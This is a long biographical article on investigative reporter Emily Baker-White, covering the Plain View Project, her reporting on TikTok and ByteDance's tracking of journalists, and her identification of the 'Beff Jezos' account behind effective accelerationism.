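# Emily Baker-White: career and reporting on TikTok, ByteDance and the technology industry

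## From law and platform policy to BuzzFeed News, up to June 2022

Emily Baker-White is an American investigative reporter and a senior writer at Forbes. She trained as a lawyer and worked on policy at Facebook and Spotify before entering journalism in 2021. She has mainly covered TikTok, the short-video app, and ByteDance, the Chinese technology company that created it. Roush (2025), in *NYFWA Impact winner Baker-White discusses TikTok coverage*, credits her with reshaping the debate about the app. Political leaders in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand cited her articles as they reduced their exposure to TikTok, and in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app's US business. ByteDance admitted in December 2022 that employees had used her TikTok data to look for her sources. In December 2023 she identified the man behind "Beff Jezos", the leading pseudonymous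 advocate of faster AI development, and in 2025 she published a book about TikTok.

Baker-White graduated from Oberlin College in Ohio and from Harvard Law School, and she clerked for a federal district judge, according to the New York Financial Writers' Association, which gave her its 2024 Impact Award. The association doesn't give years for the degrees or the clerkship. She must have graduated from Harvard in 2017 or a little earlier, because she went straight from law school to a yearlong fellowship at the Federal Community Defender Office in Philadelphia, and the project that came out of it began in 2017. The clerkship presumably came after the fellowship.

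### The Plain View Project

The fellowship was in the office's capital habeas unit, whose lawyers challenge death sentences in federal court. In an interview that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *When police officers vent on Facebook* (2019), Baker-White explained that her client faced execution for the killing of a police officer. She was assigned to investigate police brutality in the neighborhood, on the theory that jurors who knew about it might have chosen a life sentence. She found the public Facebook profiles of several local officers. One had shared a picture of a police dog baring its teeth, with the caption "I hope you run, he likes fast food." She was almost sure he had copied it from someone else, and she wanted to know how common such posts were.

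She then led the Plain View Project, a study that started in 2017, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Police Officers' Calls for Violence Undermine Public Trust*, and went public in June 2019. Her team picked eight police departments of different sizes in different regions: Philadelphia, Phoenix, Dallas, St. Louis, York in Pennsylvania, Twin Falls in Idaho, Denison in Texas and Lake County in Florida. The researchers got about 14,400 names from the public rosters and searched Facebook for accounts with a matching name and location. They then looked in each account for proof that it belonged to the officer, usually a line naming the police department as employer or, failing that, a photograph of the officer in uniform.

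Some officers did not post under their real names. Asked how the team had dealt with that, Baker-White told Armstrong (2019) of the Philadelphia Inquirer that every Facebook account has a unique number tied to all its posts and comments. Linking an account to a person still depended on the employer line or the photograph, and at least one police chief disputed a match. The head of the Twin Falls department told The Hill, in *Analysis of police officers' Facebook accounts finds hundreds of violent, racist posts*, that one of the four people listed under his department in the database had never worked there.

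The team read every public post from the accounts it had verified and kept those that might, in Baker-White's words, "erode public trust in policing." These included posts that celebrated vigilante violence or excessive force, showed bias against a group, or described people as animals or savages. The resulting searchable database held more than 5,000 posts and comments, according to YES! Magazine's *How This Database Is Tracking and Exposing Officers' Bigoted Facebook Posts* (2019). LRIS's *Officers' Social Media Posts On Matters Of Public Concern Not Protected* (2025) attributes over 3,000 of them to Philadelphia officers.

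The researchers verified accounts for about 2,800 current officers and nearly 700 former ones (The Hill printed 2,900 and 600). About one in five of the current officers, and more than two in five of the former ones, had posted something the team flagged. These shares may not hold for officers in general, because the team found accounts for only about a quarter of the names it started with, and officers who post publicly under a recognizable identity may differ from those who don't. Baker-White herself said that it was not a statistical study, but she argued that there was too much of this material to blame on a few bad officers, and she pointed to threads in which officers egged each other on. Peter Moskos, a sociologist and former Baltimore police officer, told reporters that such talk may just be a way for people in a dangerous job to show solidarity. Baker-White answered that she could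 not see how posts showing bias against a group did that.

BuzzFeed News and Injustice Watch, a nonprofit newsroom in Chicago, published stories based on the database, and police departments began disciplining officers within months. Injustice Watch's *In Plain View* (2019) reports that Dallas disciplined 13 officers, St. Louis fired two, and the Phoenix police chief announced firings, suspensions or coaching for 70. A Philadelphia judge threw out a drug conviction because of a post by the arresting officer, and a House subcommittee opened an inquiry. Philadelphia disciplined nearly 200 officers and forced out 15, but an arbitrator reversed most of the firings, as the Associated Press reported in *Philadelphia didn't violate rights of cops fired over offensive Facebook posts* (2024).

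D F Pace, a Philadelphia police inspector, sued Baker-White personally, along with the project and its fiscal sponsor, Injustice Watch, arguing that the database made him out to be a bigot. He had written "Insightful point" under a colleague's post mocking Otto Warmbier, an American student whom North Korea had just sentenced to 15 years of hard labor. Pace lost in the district court in January 2020 and again on appeal in March 2021, in an opinion by Roth (2021) for a three-judge panel. As a public official, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Injustice Watch quoted the judges as taking no position on what Pace had meant. They held only that a journalist could read his comment as support for harsh punishment of protected speech. Later in 2021, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

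Twenty of the disciplined Philadelphia officers sued the city, claiming that it had punished them for protected speech. A judge dismissed the case in February 2022, but the appeals court revived it in June 2023. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Fenico v. City of Philadelphia* (2023), the court did so because it was unclear who had written certain posts, when, and which of them had led to the discipline. The city won in October 2024. The officers had argued that disruption was unlikely because their posts had been public for years without anyone noticing, but the judge replied that the public did eventually find them.

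### Facebook, Spotify and a first job in journalism

Baker-White's next recorded job was at Facebook, one of the platforms she had been searching, where she was a product policy associate manager. According to Talking Biz News, she advised product teams on how to balance free expression, safety and the integrity of information, and helped assess whether the company's algorithmic ranking tools were fair and effective. She then became a senior policy manager at Spotify. Neither the Talking Biz News notice nor the writers' association gives dates for the two posts.

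BuzzFeed News hired her as a senior technology reporter in San Francisco, her first job in journalism. The Talking Biz News announcement is undated, but the site's numbering places it between notices dated July 14 and December 1, 2021. In her TikTok stories, she disclosed her jobs at Spotify and at Facebook, which competes directly with TikTok.

### TikTok's ownership and Project Texas

ByteDance owned all of TikTok in these years, and the app had more than a billion users, over 100 million of them American. US officials worried that the Chinese government could force ByteDance to hand over its data on those Americans. They also worried that Beijing could pressure the company to adjust the "For You" feed, the stream of videos that TikTok's algorithm picks for each user, to influence what Americans saw and thought. In 2019 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which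 reviews foreign investments for security risks, began investigating the app. In August 2020 President Donald Trump announced that he would ban it unless an American company bought it. A tentative deal with Oracle, the American software and cloud company, stalled in February 2021 after Trump left office.

In March 2022, Baker-White described Project Texas in BuzzFeed News' *Inside Project Texas, TikTok's Big Answer To US Lawmakers' China Fears*. Seven current and former employees told her how it was supposed to work. Engineers were building separate US copies of TikTok's internal systems, including the tools that track viral videos and the recommendation algorithm. Oracle would host the copies and the US user data in its data centers, and only a new American team, US Tech Services, would have access. The plan's weakness was that this team still reported, through managers in the US, to a ByteDance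 executive in China.

The later design addressed this in principle. Lawfare explained that TikTok set up a US subsidiary in July 2022 to hold the sensitive functions, with a board that would answer to CFIUS rather than ByteDance, while Oracle monitored data entering and leaving. According to TikTok's own timeline, the project started in March 2021, but staff outside the US unit did not lose access to the Oracle environment until October 2022.

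People disagreed about how much the data mattered. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told Baker-White that he had never seen a good argument for what China could learn from TikTok that it could not get from hundreds of other sources. He was more worried about influence over the algorithm. She noted in the March story that Project Texas did little to address that influence.

### The leaked recordings

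On June 17, 2022, BuzzFeed News published her report on leaked audio from more than 80 internal TikTok meetings. The full text is in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Documents for the record* (2023). The meetings ranged from small ones with company leaders and consultants to presentations for the whole policy staff, and she had screenshots and other documents to check the recordings against. In 14 statements, nine TikTok employees indicated that engineers in China had access to US user data at least between September 2021 and January 2022. "Everything is seen in China," a member of the Trust and Safety department said in one meeting. A director described an engineer in Beijing as a "Master Admin" with access to everything.

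At a Senate hearing in October 2021, Michael Beckerman, TikTok's head of public policy for the Americas, had testified under oath that a "world-renowned, US-based security team" decided who could see the data. But on the tapes, eight employees described cases in which American staff had to ask colleagues in China how US data was moving, because they lacked the permission or the knowledge to find out themselves. Baker-White concluded that TikTok may have misled lawmakers, users and the public.

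The "may" is fair because TikTok had never claimed that nobody in China could reach the data. Its security chief wrote in 2020 that the company's goal was to *minimize* such access, and Beckerman confirmed to the senators that TikTok had engineers in China. The recordings did more to undermine the claim that Americans were in control.

Fourteen of the recordings involved consultants from Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor helping to move the data. One consultant complained that there was "some backdoor to access user data in almost all" of the internal tools. In four other recordings, the employees responsible for a tool could not work out what some parts of it did. The recordings also showed that the promised protection was narrow. Public videos, profiles and comments would stay outside the Oracle arrangement, in a Virginia data center where ByteDance staff in Beijing might still be able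 to access them. A TikTok security executive said that Oracle was supplying only "bare metal", on which TikTok would run its own software. One policy employee doubted that any of this would keep out the engineers in China, since they had built the tools.

TikTok's spokesperson, Maureen Shanahan, did not rebut the individual examples but sent a short statement about wanting to "remove any doubt about the security of US user data" and about hiring outside experts to test the company's defenses. Shortly before the story appeared, TikTok announced that it was routing all US traffic to Oracle's cloud, though it still kept backups in its own data centers in the US and Singapore. A Booz Allen spokesperson said that something in Baker-White's account was inaccurate but would not say what. When senators wrote to TikTok about the story, its chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, replied that the article contained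 errors. He also said that the Chinese Communist Party had never asked for US user data and that ByteDance would refuse if it did, as Tubefilter reported.

Nothing Baker-White reported from the recordings contradicts Chew on that last point. The recordings concern access by ByteDance's employees, and none of the statements she published describes data reaching the Chinese government. She wrote that in the vast majority of cases, the staff in China were viewing US data as part of the work to shut off that access. The recordings end in January 2022, so they cannot show whether the finished Project Texas worked. Outsiders also had to trust BuzzFeed News about the audio. Gizmodo reported in *TikTok Leak Alleges User Data Isn't Private* that it could not independently confirm the recordings.

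Patrick Spaulding Ryan, who led TikTok's security compliance until June 2022, later supported Baker-White's reporting. He told Fortune (2024) that employees routinely shared US user data on messaging and work systems that ByteDance controlled, where staff in China could snoop on it. A second former employee, who left in early 2023, backed his account, which makes it harder to treat what Baker-White heard as a few careless remarks in meetings.

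Washington reacted quickly. By July 8, Carpenter (2022) was calling the response the most aggressive assault on TikTok's American business since Trump's attempted ban, in *TikTok's tricky standoff with American lawmakers is heating up*. Former employees kept talking to Baker-White, who told CNN that they felt "weird" about the power ByteDance had gained in the US through the app. By then she was already leaving BuzzFeed News. The week after the story ran, Forbes announced that it had hired her and three colleagues, in a staff memo that Roush reprinted in *Forbes hires four BuzzFeed tech news staffers*. In the memo, Forbes promised readers more scoops of the same kind.

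## Forbes and ByteDance's tracking of journalists, July 2022 to 2023

Baker-White moved to Forbes in July 2022 with several BuzzFeed News colleagues. Roush (2022) reported in *Forbes hires Paczkowski from BuzzFeed News* that John Paczkowski, who had led BuzzFeed News' technology team, was due to take over Forbes' technology coverage on July 11. His deputy, Katharine Schwab, and the reporters Richard Nieva and Sarah Emerson followed him. By July 5 Baker-White had reported in Forbes that the Senate Intelligence Committee wanted the Federal Trade Commission to investigate TikTok for deception, a request that followed her story on the leaked recordings. Meanwhile, ByteDance had begun an investigation to find the leakers, which Forbes later said was known internally as Project Raven.

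In August she reported that 300 current TikTok and ByteDance employees had LinkedIn profiles listing earlier jobs in Chinese state media. Twenty-three appeared to belong to ByteDance directors. Fifteen showed the person working for ByteDance and a state outlet at the same time, according to a Heritage Foundation paper that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce later put in its hearing record. ByteDance replied that it hired purely on professional ability and that its businesses in China employed people who had worked in government or state media. A past job at a state outlet does not show that someone takes orders from Beijing. The 15 overlapping jobs are harder to explain, although the owners could have forgotten to update their profiles.

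### The October report and the denial

On October 20, 2022, Forbes published Baker-White's report that a Beijing-led team at ByteDance had planned to use TikTok to monitor the locations of specific Americans. The team, called Internal Audit and Risk Control, normally investigated employees for leaks, conflicts of interest and other misconduct. Its head, Song Ye, worked in Beijing and reported to ByteDance's chief executive, Rubo Liang. According to internal materials Baker-White reviewed, in at least two cases the team had planned to collect location data about a US citizen who had never worked for the company. She wrote that the materials left it unclear whether anyone had collected the data.

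The audit team requested data through a system that employees called the "green channel." Records showed that some requests for US employees' data had pulled it from mainland China. A TikTok spokesperson told Forbes that the app worked out users' approximate locations from their IP addresses for purposes such as choosing ads and detecting fraud. Neither TikTok nor ByteDance would say whether the audit team had targeted journalists, activists, public figures or members of the US government.

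After the story appeared, TikTok wrote on Twitter that the app had "never been used to 'target'" any of those groups and that it "could not monitor U.S. users in the way the article suggested." The second statement may have relied on the difference between approximate and exact locations, but an investigator does not need an exact location to find out whether two people used the same café's Wi-Fi. Readers had little basis for choosing between the two accounts because Forbes had withheld the purpose of the planned surveillance to protect its sources. It is unclear whether the people who wrote the denial knew what the audit team had done.

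On October 25, Baker-White reported that the team had repeatedly investigated Roland Cloutier, who as TikTok's security chief had been trying to reduce access from China to US data. The team alleged that he had steered contracts worth millions of dollars to friends. Some current and former employees called this a pretext for forcing him out, but Forbes saw no materials that settled whether the allegations were true.

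On November 28 she described a fraud risk assessment that members of the same department had written in late 2021, after about 90 interviews. They warned that it was "frequently difficult or impossible" to verify what the company told government agencies, and that the company could not reliably preserve internal messages that investigators might subpoena. ByteDance called the document "largely inaccurate" and said it was nearly two years old, although it was about one year old. A spokesperson did not answer when Forbes asked which points were wrong.

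### The admission and the dismissals

An outside law firm, which Forbes identified as Covington & Burling, investigated the October allegations for ByteDance. Covington had represented TikTok in litigation against the US government. On December 22, TikTok's general counsel, Erich Andersen, emailed employees the findings. Several staff members had obtained data from the TikTok accounts of "a former BuzzFeed reporter and a Financial Times reporter," and of a small number of people connected to them. The former BuzzFeed reporter was Baker-White, and the Financial Times reporter was Cristina Criddle, who covered technology from London. The New York Times broke the news, and Forbes published its own account that afternoon.

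A TikTok communications employee phoned Baker-White that morning, told her that she was affected and apologized. Criddle described her own call in The Irish Times' *TikTok spied on me. Why?* (2023). A TikTok public relations director told her, "as a courtesy," to read a New York Times story about ByteDance and then call back. The director confirmed that Criddle was one of the journalists only when she called back.

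ByteDance fired Chris Lepitak, its chief internal auditor, whom it had suspended after the October story. It also fired two other employees, one in the US and one in China. Song Ye, Lepitak's boss, resigned. Wagner (2022) reports in *TikTok's latest data privacy blunder will 'significantly' undermine public trust* that Liang told staff "the misconduct of a few individuals" would badly damage public trust in the company. Chew, TikTok's chief executive, wrote that the conduct was "not at all representative" of the company's principles.

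### How the tracking worked

TikTok can see the IP address from which someone uses the app. Devices on the same Wi-Fi network usually share an address, so two accounts that use the same one at about the same time may belong to people in the same building. Baker-White told the German site netzpolitik.org, in an interview titled *TikTok was scared and freaked out*, that ByteDance staff pulled the IP addresses linked to her private account and compared them with those linked to employees' accounts. They were looking for an employee who had shared a network with her, for instance in a café or a library.

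TikTok confirmed to the BBC that its staff had done the same with Criddle's data, according to BBC News' *TikTok tracked UK journalist via her cat's account*. Criddle had set up her account in the name of her cat, Buffy, and its description did not mention her own name or job. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at Surrey University, said someone must have done "some extra digging" to connect it with her.

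In this invented example, an investigator suspects that Ana, Ben or Chloe is leaking to a reporter. All three suspects and the reporter have TikTok on their phones.

| Time | Reporter's address | Employee's address | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | 203.0.113.7 (café Wi-Fi) | Ana: 203.0.113.7 | Ana met the reporter at the café | True match |
| Wednesday, 18:00 | 198.51.100.20 (library Wi-Fi) | Ben: 198.51.100.20 | Ben was returning a book and has never met the reporter | Chance match |
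| Friday, 13:00 | 192.0.2.44 (home Wi-Fi) | Chloe: 192.0.2.90 (office Wi-Fi) | Chloe met the reporter in a park, and both had left their phones behind | Missed meeting |

The investigator cannot tell Ana from Ben by the addresses alone, and Chloe looks innocent because nothing in the log would expose her. If Ana's address matched the reporter's again in other places, the suspicion against her would grow, because strangers seldom cross paths repeatedly. But the more employees the investigator checks, the more people like Ben will turn up.

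Investigators can also look up an IP address's location, but the result may be no more precise than a city, which helps little if the reporter lives in the same city as many of the employees. Andersen's email gave this imprecision as one reason the plan failed, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China's ByteDance admits to using TikTok data to track journalists* (2022).

### Protecting sources

Baker-White said that the comparison did not reveal any of her sources, and TikTok told the BBC that it had not identified Criddle's either. Baker-White's working habits may have helped. She said that she meets sources with pen and paper and no electronic devices, so her meetings would look like Chloe's in the example. Sources can also contact her through the encrypted services Signal and Proton Mail, or SecureDrop, a system for sending documents to journalists anonymously. A confidential source inside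 the company first told her about the tracking, and she then saw internal materials that confirmed it. She removed TikTok from her phone.

In Nieman Reports' *Now I Know Why My Wife Was Fired from Her Government Job*, Baker-White said that she had never feared for her physical safety but that some of her sources feared the company or the Chinese government. Others might fear the US government or a private citizen, so she tries to learn what each source is afraid of before deciding how to protect them. As far as she knew, none of her sensitive contacts had come to harm because of the monitoring.

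She could not be certain, because ByteDance has disclosed little about what its staff collected. Criddle asked the company 15 questions, including when the tracking took place, what data staff obtained and what they did with it. By May 2023 it had not fully answered them. That February, Criddle had also found an iPhone she did not own logged in to her account. TikTok could not explain the device but said it had found no inappropriate access in January or February.

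### Who was tracked, and who approved it

ByteDance and Forbes disagreed about how many journalists the audit team had tracked. Forbes wrote that internal materials showed surveillance of Schwab and Nieva as well as Baker-White. A ByteDance spokesperson, Jennifer Banks, said the company had found no evidence concerning any Forbes journalist except Baker-White but was still investigating. Reporters Without Borders' *RSF says ByteDance must provide clear, detailed explanations about its spying* (2023) counts at least four tracked journalists, including Criddle. That count is not clearly independent support for Forbes, because the group cites no evidence of its own about Schwab and Nieva.

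Forbes' account of Schwab and Nieva is more believable than the company's statement that it found no evidence, because TikTok had flatly denied Baker-White's October story before ByteDance confirmed its main point. Some caution is still warranted, since Forbes described its documents without reproducing them and Baker-White was writing about an operation aimed at herself.

Forbes and ByteDance also disagreed about responsibility. ByteDance said that it had not approved the tactics, according to Democracy Now!'s *TikTok Admits Its Workers Spied on Journalists* (2022). The documents Forbes reviewed showed that ByteDance employees in China approved Project Raven and that the company's Chief Security and Privacy Office took part. Catherine Razzano, TikTok's head of global legal compliance, also knew of the project, but Banks said she had not learned about the surveillance of journalists until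 late October. Razzano could have known of the leak investigation without knowing that it included reporters' accounts. Similarly, the employees' approval of Project Raven does not prove that they approved the tracking.

The phrase "a few individuals" understates how senior they were. Lepitak ran the internal audit team, and Song reported directly to the chief executive. Baker-White said there were a few bad apples "but there were also a few bad apple bosses." Nothing Forbes published shows that Liang or Chew knew about the tracking.

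In *TikTok team accused of spying had a history of employee complaints*, however, former employees told Matsakis (2023) that the company's leaders had given the team a great deal of freedom. Charles Bahr, who worked in TikTok's Berlin office, said that former law enforcement officials had interviewed him half a dozen times over nine months. Documents he provided showed that neither his manager nor his human resources representative had known about the investigation. After the scandal, ByteDance split the team, moving investigations to the legal department and auditing to the chief financial officer, and said it would create a council to oversee investigations.

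Matsakis pointed out that the company had spied on its own employees and the reporters who covered it, while officials in Washington mostly worried about the Chinese government spying on the public. Baker-White had noted in October that Uber and Facebook had reportedly tracked journalists too. None of the evidence that she or the company made public shows that the Chinese government had a part in Project Raven. The episode did show that a team answering to Beijing could obtain an American user's data for a purpose unrelated to running the app. ByteDance tracked Criddle in the summer of 2022, before Project Texas had cut off access for staff outside TikTok's US unit, so her case does little to show whether the finished project would have stopped such requests.

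The political damage was still considerable. TikTok told Platformer (*Why TikTok's future has never been so cloudy*, 2023) that it had reached the outline of a security deal with the US government by August 2022. After ByteDance admitted the tracking, Mark Warner, the Democratic chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forbes that Congress might soon have to step in. But the tracking did not start the movement against the app. Before the admission, several states had barred TikTok from government devices, and the Senate had voted to do the same for federal devices.

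### The criminal investigation and Congress

In *The FBI And DOJ Are Investigating ByteDance's Use Of TikTok To Spy*, published on March 16, 2023, Baker-White (2023) revealed a federal investigation into the tracking of journalists, including herself. One source told her that the fraud section of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, working with federal prosecutors in the Eastern District of Virginia, had subpoenaed ByteDance. Two sources said the FBI was conducting interviews, though she could not establish whether these were connected to the subpoena. ByteDance said it would cooperate with any official investigation. The next day, three people familiar with the matter confirmed the investigation to ABC News and said it had begun in late 2022, after the company's admission.

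A week after her story, Chew testified before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The committee entered 18 documents into the record, and Baker-White had written five of them: her BuzzFeed News story on the leaked recordings and four Forbes articles on the audit team, the risk assessment and the tracking. The Republican majority submitted four of the five, and Neal Dunn, a Republican member, submitted the other. Baker-White had also contributed to a sixth, an article by her Forbes colleague Alexandra Levine about how TikTok employees could still access Indian users' data after India banned the app. Democrats submitted three documents that challenged the case for a ban.

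A Heritage Foundation paper by Kara Frederick shows how advocates of a ban used Baker-White's work. It cited the LinkedIn findings, Project Raven and "heating," the practice of employees picking videos to go viral, which Baker-White had covered in Forbes in January 2023. Frederick warned that heating could help spread Chinese propaganda. Employees' ability to boost videos does not show that anyone used it to spread propaganda, but it did mean that a video's reach could depend on an employee's choice as well as on the algorithm. Frederick also wrote that ByteDance had conceded monitoring at least two US journalists. The company had confirmed only one, since Criddle worked in London.

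At the hearing, the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, asked Chew whether he could be completely certain that employees could not target other Americans in the same way. According to The Irish Times, he began, "I disagree with the characterisation that it is spying," and would not answer yes or no. Baker-White thought the lawmakers had treated him very unfairly because they asked questions and then did not let him answer. She said she had learned little from the session.

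Members of Congress continued to use her reporting. On November 1, 2023, she reported in Forbes that Chinese regulators had inspected Feishu, ByteDance's internal workplace platform, in October 2022. Members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023) cited the story in a letter to the FBI on December 7. They wrote that Feishu held TikTok employees' chats, documents and other business records. TikTok maintained that the inspectors had not seen proprietary information, a claim the members said "strains credulity." They feared that the visit had put US user data at risk but did not say the inspectors had taken any.

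In the same letter, the members wrote that they understood the journalist investigation to be under way and asked for a classified briefing by December 22. The House Select Committee on the CCP repeated the request in a statement the following week, the latest known official mention of the case. It is unclear whether prosecutors brought charges or closed the investigation. In *Information Looking for People*, a review of Baker-White's book, Barrett (2026) retells the tracking and the company's apology but does not mention a criminal investigation. TikTok's $400 million settlement with the Justice Department over children's privacy (Ortutay, 2026) ended a different case, a lawsuit the government filed in 2024.

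## Identifying "Beff Jezos", December 2023

On December 1, 2023, Baker-White reported in Forbes that Guillaume Verdon was the person behind @BasedBeffJezos, an account on X, formerly Twitter. Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, was running Extropic, a startup that designs AI hardware. As "Beff Jezos," a play on the name of Amazon's founder, he was the leading voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), an online movement that wants people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. Alex Konrad, another Forbes journalist, contributed to the story.

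Baker-White is not known to have explained publicly why she took up the subject. She was a technology reporter at a business magazine, and the argument over how fast to develop AI had just become major news. In mid-November, OpenAI's board had fired chief executive Sam Altman and reinstated him within days.

### What effective accelerationism claimed

Verdon announced the movement in May 2022 in a post he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost," according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. He also wrote a manifesto with a co-founder who posts as Bayeslord. Roose quotes its goal, to "usher in the next evolution of consciousness, creating unthinkable next-generation lifeforms," in his December 2023 New York Times column *The Automation Race*.

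Verdon explained his reasoning four weeks after the Forbes story, in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He argues from physics that arrangements of matter that are better at capturing energy and giving it off as heat are far more likely to come about. Life is one of these arrangements, he says, so life and civilization tend to grow. He adds that expecting a better future makes it more likely, while pessimism helps bring about decline. He concludes that the choice is to "grow or die," so slowing down is not an option.

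The conclusion doesn't follow from the physics, because a process can be likely without being good, and a civilization could capture more energy while humans did badly. Peter Park, an AI researcher at MIT, told Roose that e/acc was "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI." Verdon told Fridman he thought humans would most likely augment themselves with AI and exist alongside AI with no biological basis.

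The movement's main opponents were AI safety advocates, who study and try to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, and effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could destroy humanity. The movement's name was itself a jab at effective altruism. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Accelerationists called people with such views "doomers" or "decels," short for decelerationists. Verdon said that OpenAI had almost been lost to "this ideology" in November.

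Despite the insults, both founders said they supported efforts to align AI with human welfare, and Bayeslord wrote that "reliability engineering is valuable work." They disagreed with their opponents about who should make AI safe. Verdon argued that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that customers would then choose the reliable systems. When Fridman read him a proposal that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, Verdon called the figure arbitrary. He expected independent auditors to appear without a law requiring them, because customers would want proof of reliability. He was more afraid that governments and the largest AI companies would form a cartel.

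Liability could handle ordinary product failures, but it is a weak answer to the people Verdon was arguing with, because they feared disasters so large that no company could pay for them.

Roose at first dismissed the movement as a fringe novelty. Then Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, began turning up in its live audio chats. In October 2023 Andreessen listed Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, also backed e/acc. The New Atlantis lists other supporters: Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion; Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of Intercom; and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former government official. Some of these people put "e/acc" in their online profiles, which was easy to do and doesn't show that they accepted the manifesto's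 views about new forms of life.

### How Forbes connected the account to Verdon

Verdon had not publicly linked himself to the "Beff Jezos" account or to his company. He said his silence about the company was a habit he had picked up at X, Alphabet's secretive research laboratory, and that Forbes had uncovered both links.

The main evidence linking Verdon to the account was his voice. He had given talks as a physicist under his own name and had spoken as Beff Jezos in live audio conversations on X. Fridman said the journalists had made the match mainly by comparing the two sets of recordings, and Verdon agreed. Deana's newsletter item from the following week, *e/acc memelord Beff Jezos, doxxed*, also credits voice forensics and online research.

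Verdon said the reporters also searched company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission and looked at his private Facebook account. The filings are public, and startups that raise money privately often have to name their executives in them. Verdon didn't explain how the reporters had seen the account.

He recalled that on a Thursday, possibly the day before publication, the first reporter had only some of the information. Then colleagues across Forbes combined their notes, "and now they had way too much." The journalists contacted his investors, who warned him that the story was coming. He decided to confirm that he was Beff Jezos and disclose that he was running a company because, he said, "they had me cornered."

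### The dispute over naming him

Forbes justified naming Verdon by saying the public had an interest in knowing who led an influential movement. Verdon recalled the journalists giving him this reason. Mike Solana's *Thot Police*, an angry attack on the story that Pirate Wires (2023) ran the next day, includes the same reason. Solana said he had reviewed some of Baker-White's emails, and reported that she and her editors had settled on "public interest" before she named Verdon. He also wrote that Konrad had defended the story on X, but didn't describe the defense. Neither journalist had answered Solana's request for comment when he published.

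Solana founded Pirate Wires and was an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel co-founded. Extropic did not name Founders Fund among its investors, but Solana worked in the industry Baker-White was writing about. Pirate Wires regularly attacks critics of the technology industry. Longreads notes that it faulted the head of NPR for "ideological opposition to Silicon Valley."

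He argued that Verdon, who had an early-stage startup and 50,000 followers, had too little power to justify the story. He believed Baker-White's real targets were Andreessen and Tan, and that she wanted to warn anonymous posters not to side with them. He offered no evidence of that motive. The emails he described suggest that Forbes discussed whether the public had a reason to know the name, as editors should before publishing it.

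Solana also accused Baker-White of implying that Verdon was a white nationalist. The passage he quoted attributes racism to Nick Land, a British philosopher whose writing about capitalism and technology influenced the movement. Roose also wrote that e/acc borrowed from Land and that Land had later endorsed far-right ideas about race. Linking e/acc to Land is fair as intellectual history, but it could give readers a worse impression of Verdon than the evidence supports. Solana said Verdon had never written a post that would justify that impression.

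Solana's claim that Verdon gave the interview under "extreme emotional duress" fits Verdon's description of being cornered. But Forbes had to contact Verdon before publishing, and not doing so would have been less fair to him. Solana thought Verdon should have refused to talk because Baker-White would then have had little more than an unverified name, but Verdon believed the reporters already had enough. Solana also complained that Baker-White had reshared a post in which, by his account, another journalist portrayed Verdon as happily complicit in his own unmasking. What Verdon told Fridman makes it hard to believe that he was happy to take part.

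People also disagreed about whether the story was doxing. Most dictionaries define the word broadly enough to cover publishing an anonymous person's name against their wishes, as Forbes did. Kelly McBride, a journalism ethicist, defined it more narrowly as an act meant to intimidate someone, in The Click's *Why Is It Hard for Journalists To Understand What ‘Doxxing’ Is?*, an article about other cases. The Forbes story fits her definition only if Solana was right about the motive. Solana himself thought the argument over the word distracted from the question of whether people have a right to speak anonymously.

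The blogger Scott Alexander had less reason than Solana to take Verdon's side, since he disagreed with the accelerationists and complained that they didn't answer their critics. But he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305* that "doxxing isn't acceptable." He blocked Baker-White on X, promised not to link to Forbes for at least a year and said he would never give its journalists an interview. Alexander wasn't neutral about anonymity, because The New York Times had published his full name in 2021. People had excused that by pointing out that he had revealed his name elsewhere. He argued that they could not say the same about Verdon, whom Forbes had identified by his voice.

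Two earlier articles set out general standards for naming people. An editor at CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, wrote that naming someone against their will should be a rare exception that requires the public to have a "compelling interest". Fortune (2022) defended naming the pseudonymous founders of the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of digital art, arguing that their wealth gave them power. BuzzFeed News had identified two of them while Baker-White worked there. The wealth argument hardly applies to Verdon, who said he had sold his car and moved in with his parents to start his company. Any compelling interest in his name had to come from his influence or from what the name revealed.

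### Influence, benefit and cost

Verdon's account was small for X, with 50,000 followers, but he had more reach than that suggests because a few unusually powerful people paid attention to him. Andreessen had praised him in a widely read manifesto, and Altman had jokingly replied to one of his posts, "you cannot out-accelerate me." Verdon told Fridman, in explaining why he had needed anonymity, that many executives at AI companies "really cared what our community thought" about their moves. That undercuts Solana's picture of a man with little influence. Solana called e/acc "just a funny, technologically progressive meme," but Verdon described it as a movement he had set out to engineer, which also weakens that picture.

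None of this shows that Verdon changed a law or a company's decision. Andreessen and Tan may have liked e/acc because it matched what they already believed.

Naming Verdon let readers see that the man urging the world to build AI faster also ran a company that hoped to sell the hardware for it. He accused the largest AI companies of supporting regulation to protect themselves from competitors, and he told Fridman that Nvidia's dominance in AI chips was a dangerous point of failure. Either criticism could be correct, but Extropic stood to gain if people acted on it. Tan, who had promoted the movement, was also an Extropic investor, according to TechPowerUp. It is unclear whether he knew that the company and the movement had the same founder.

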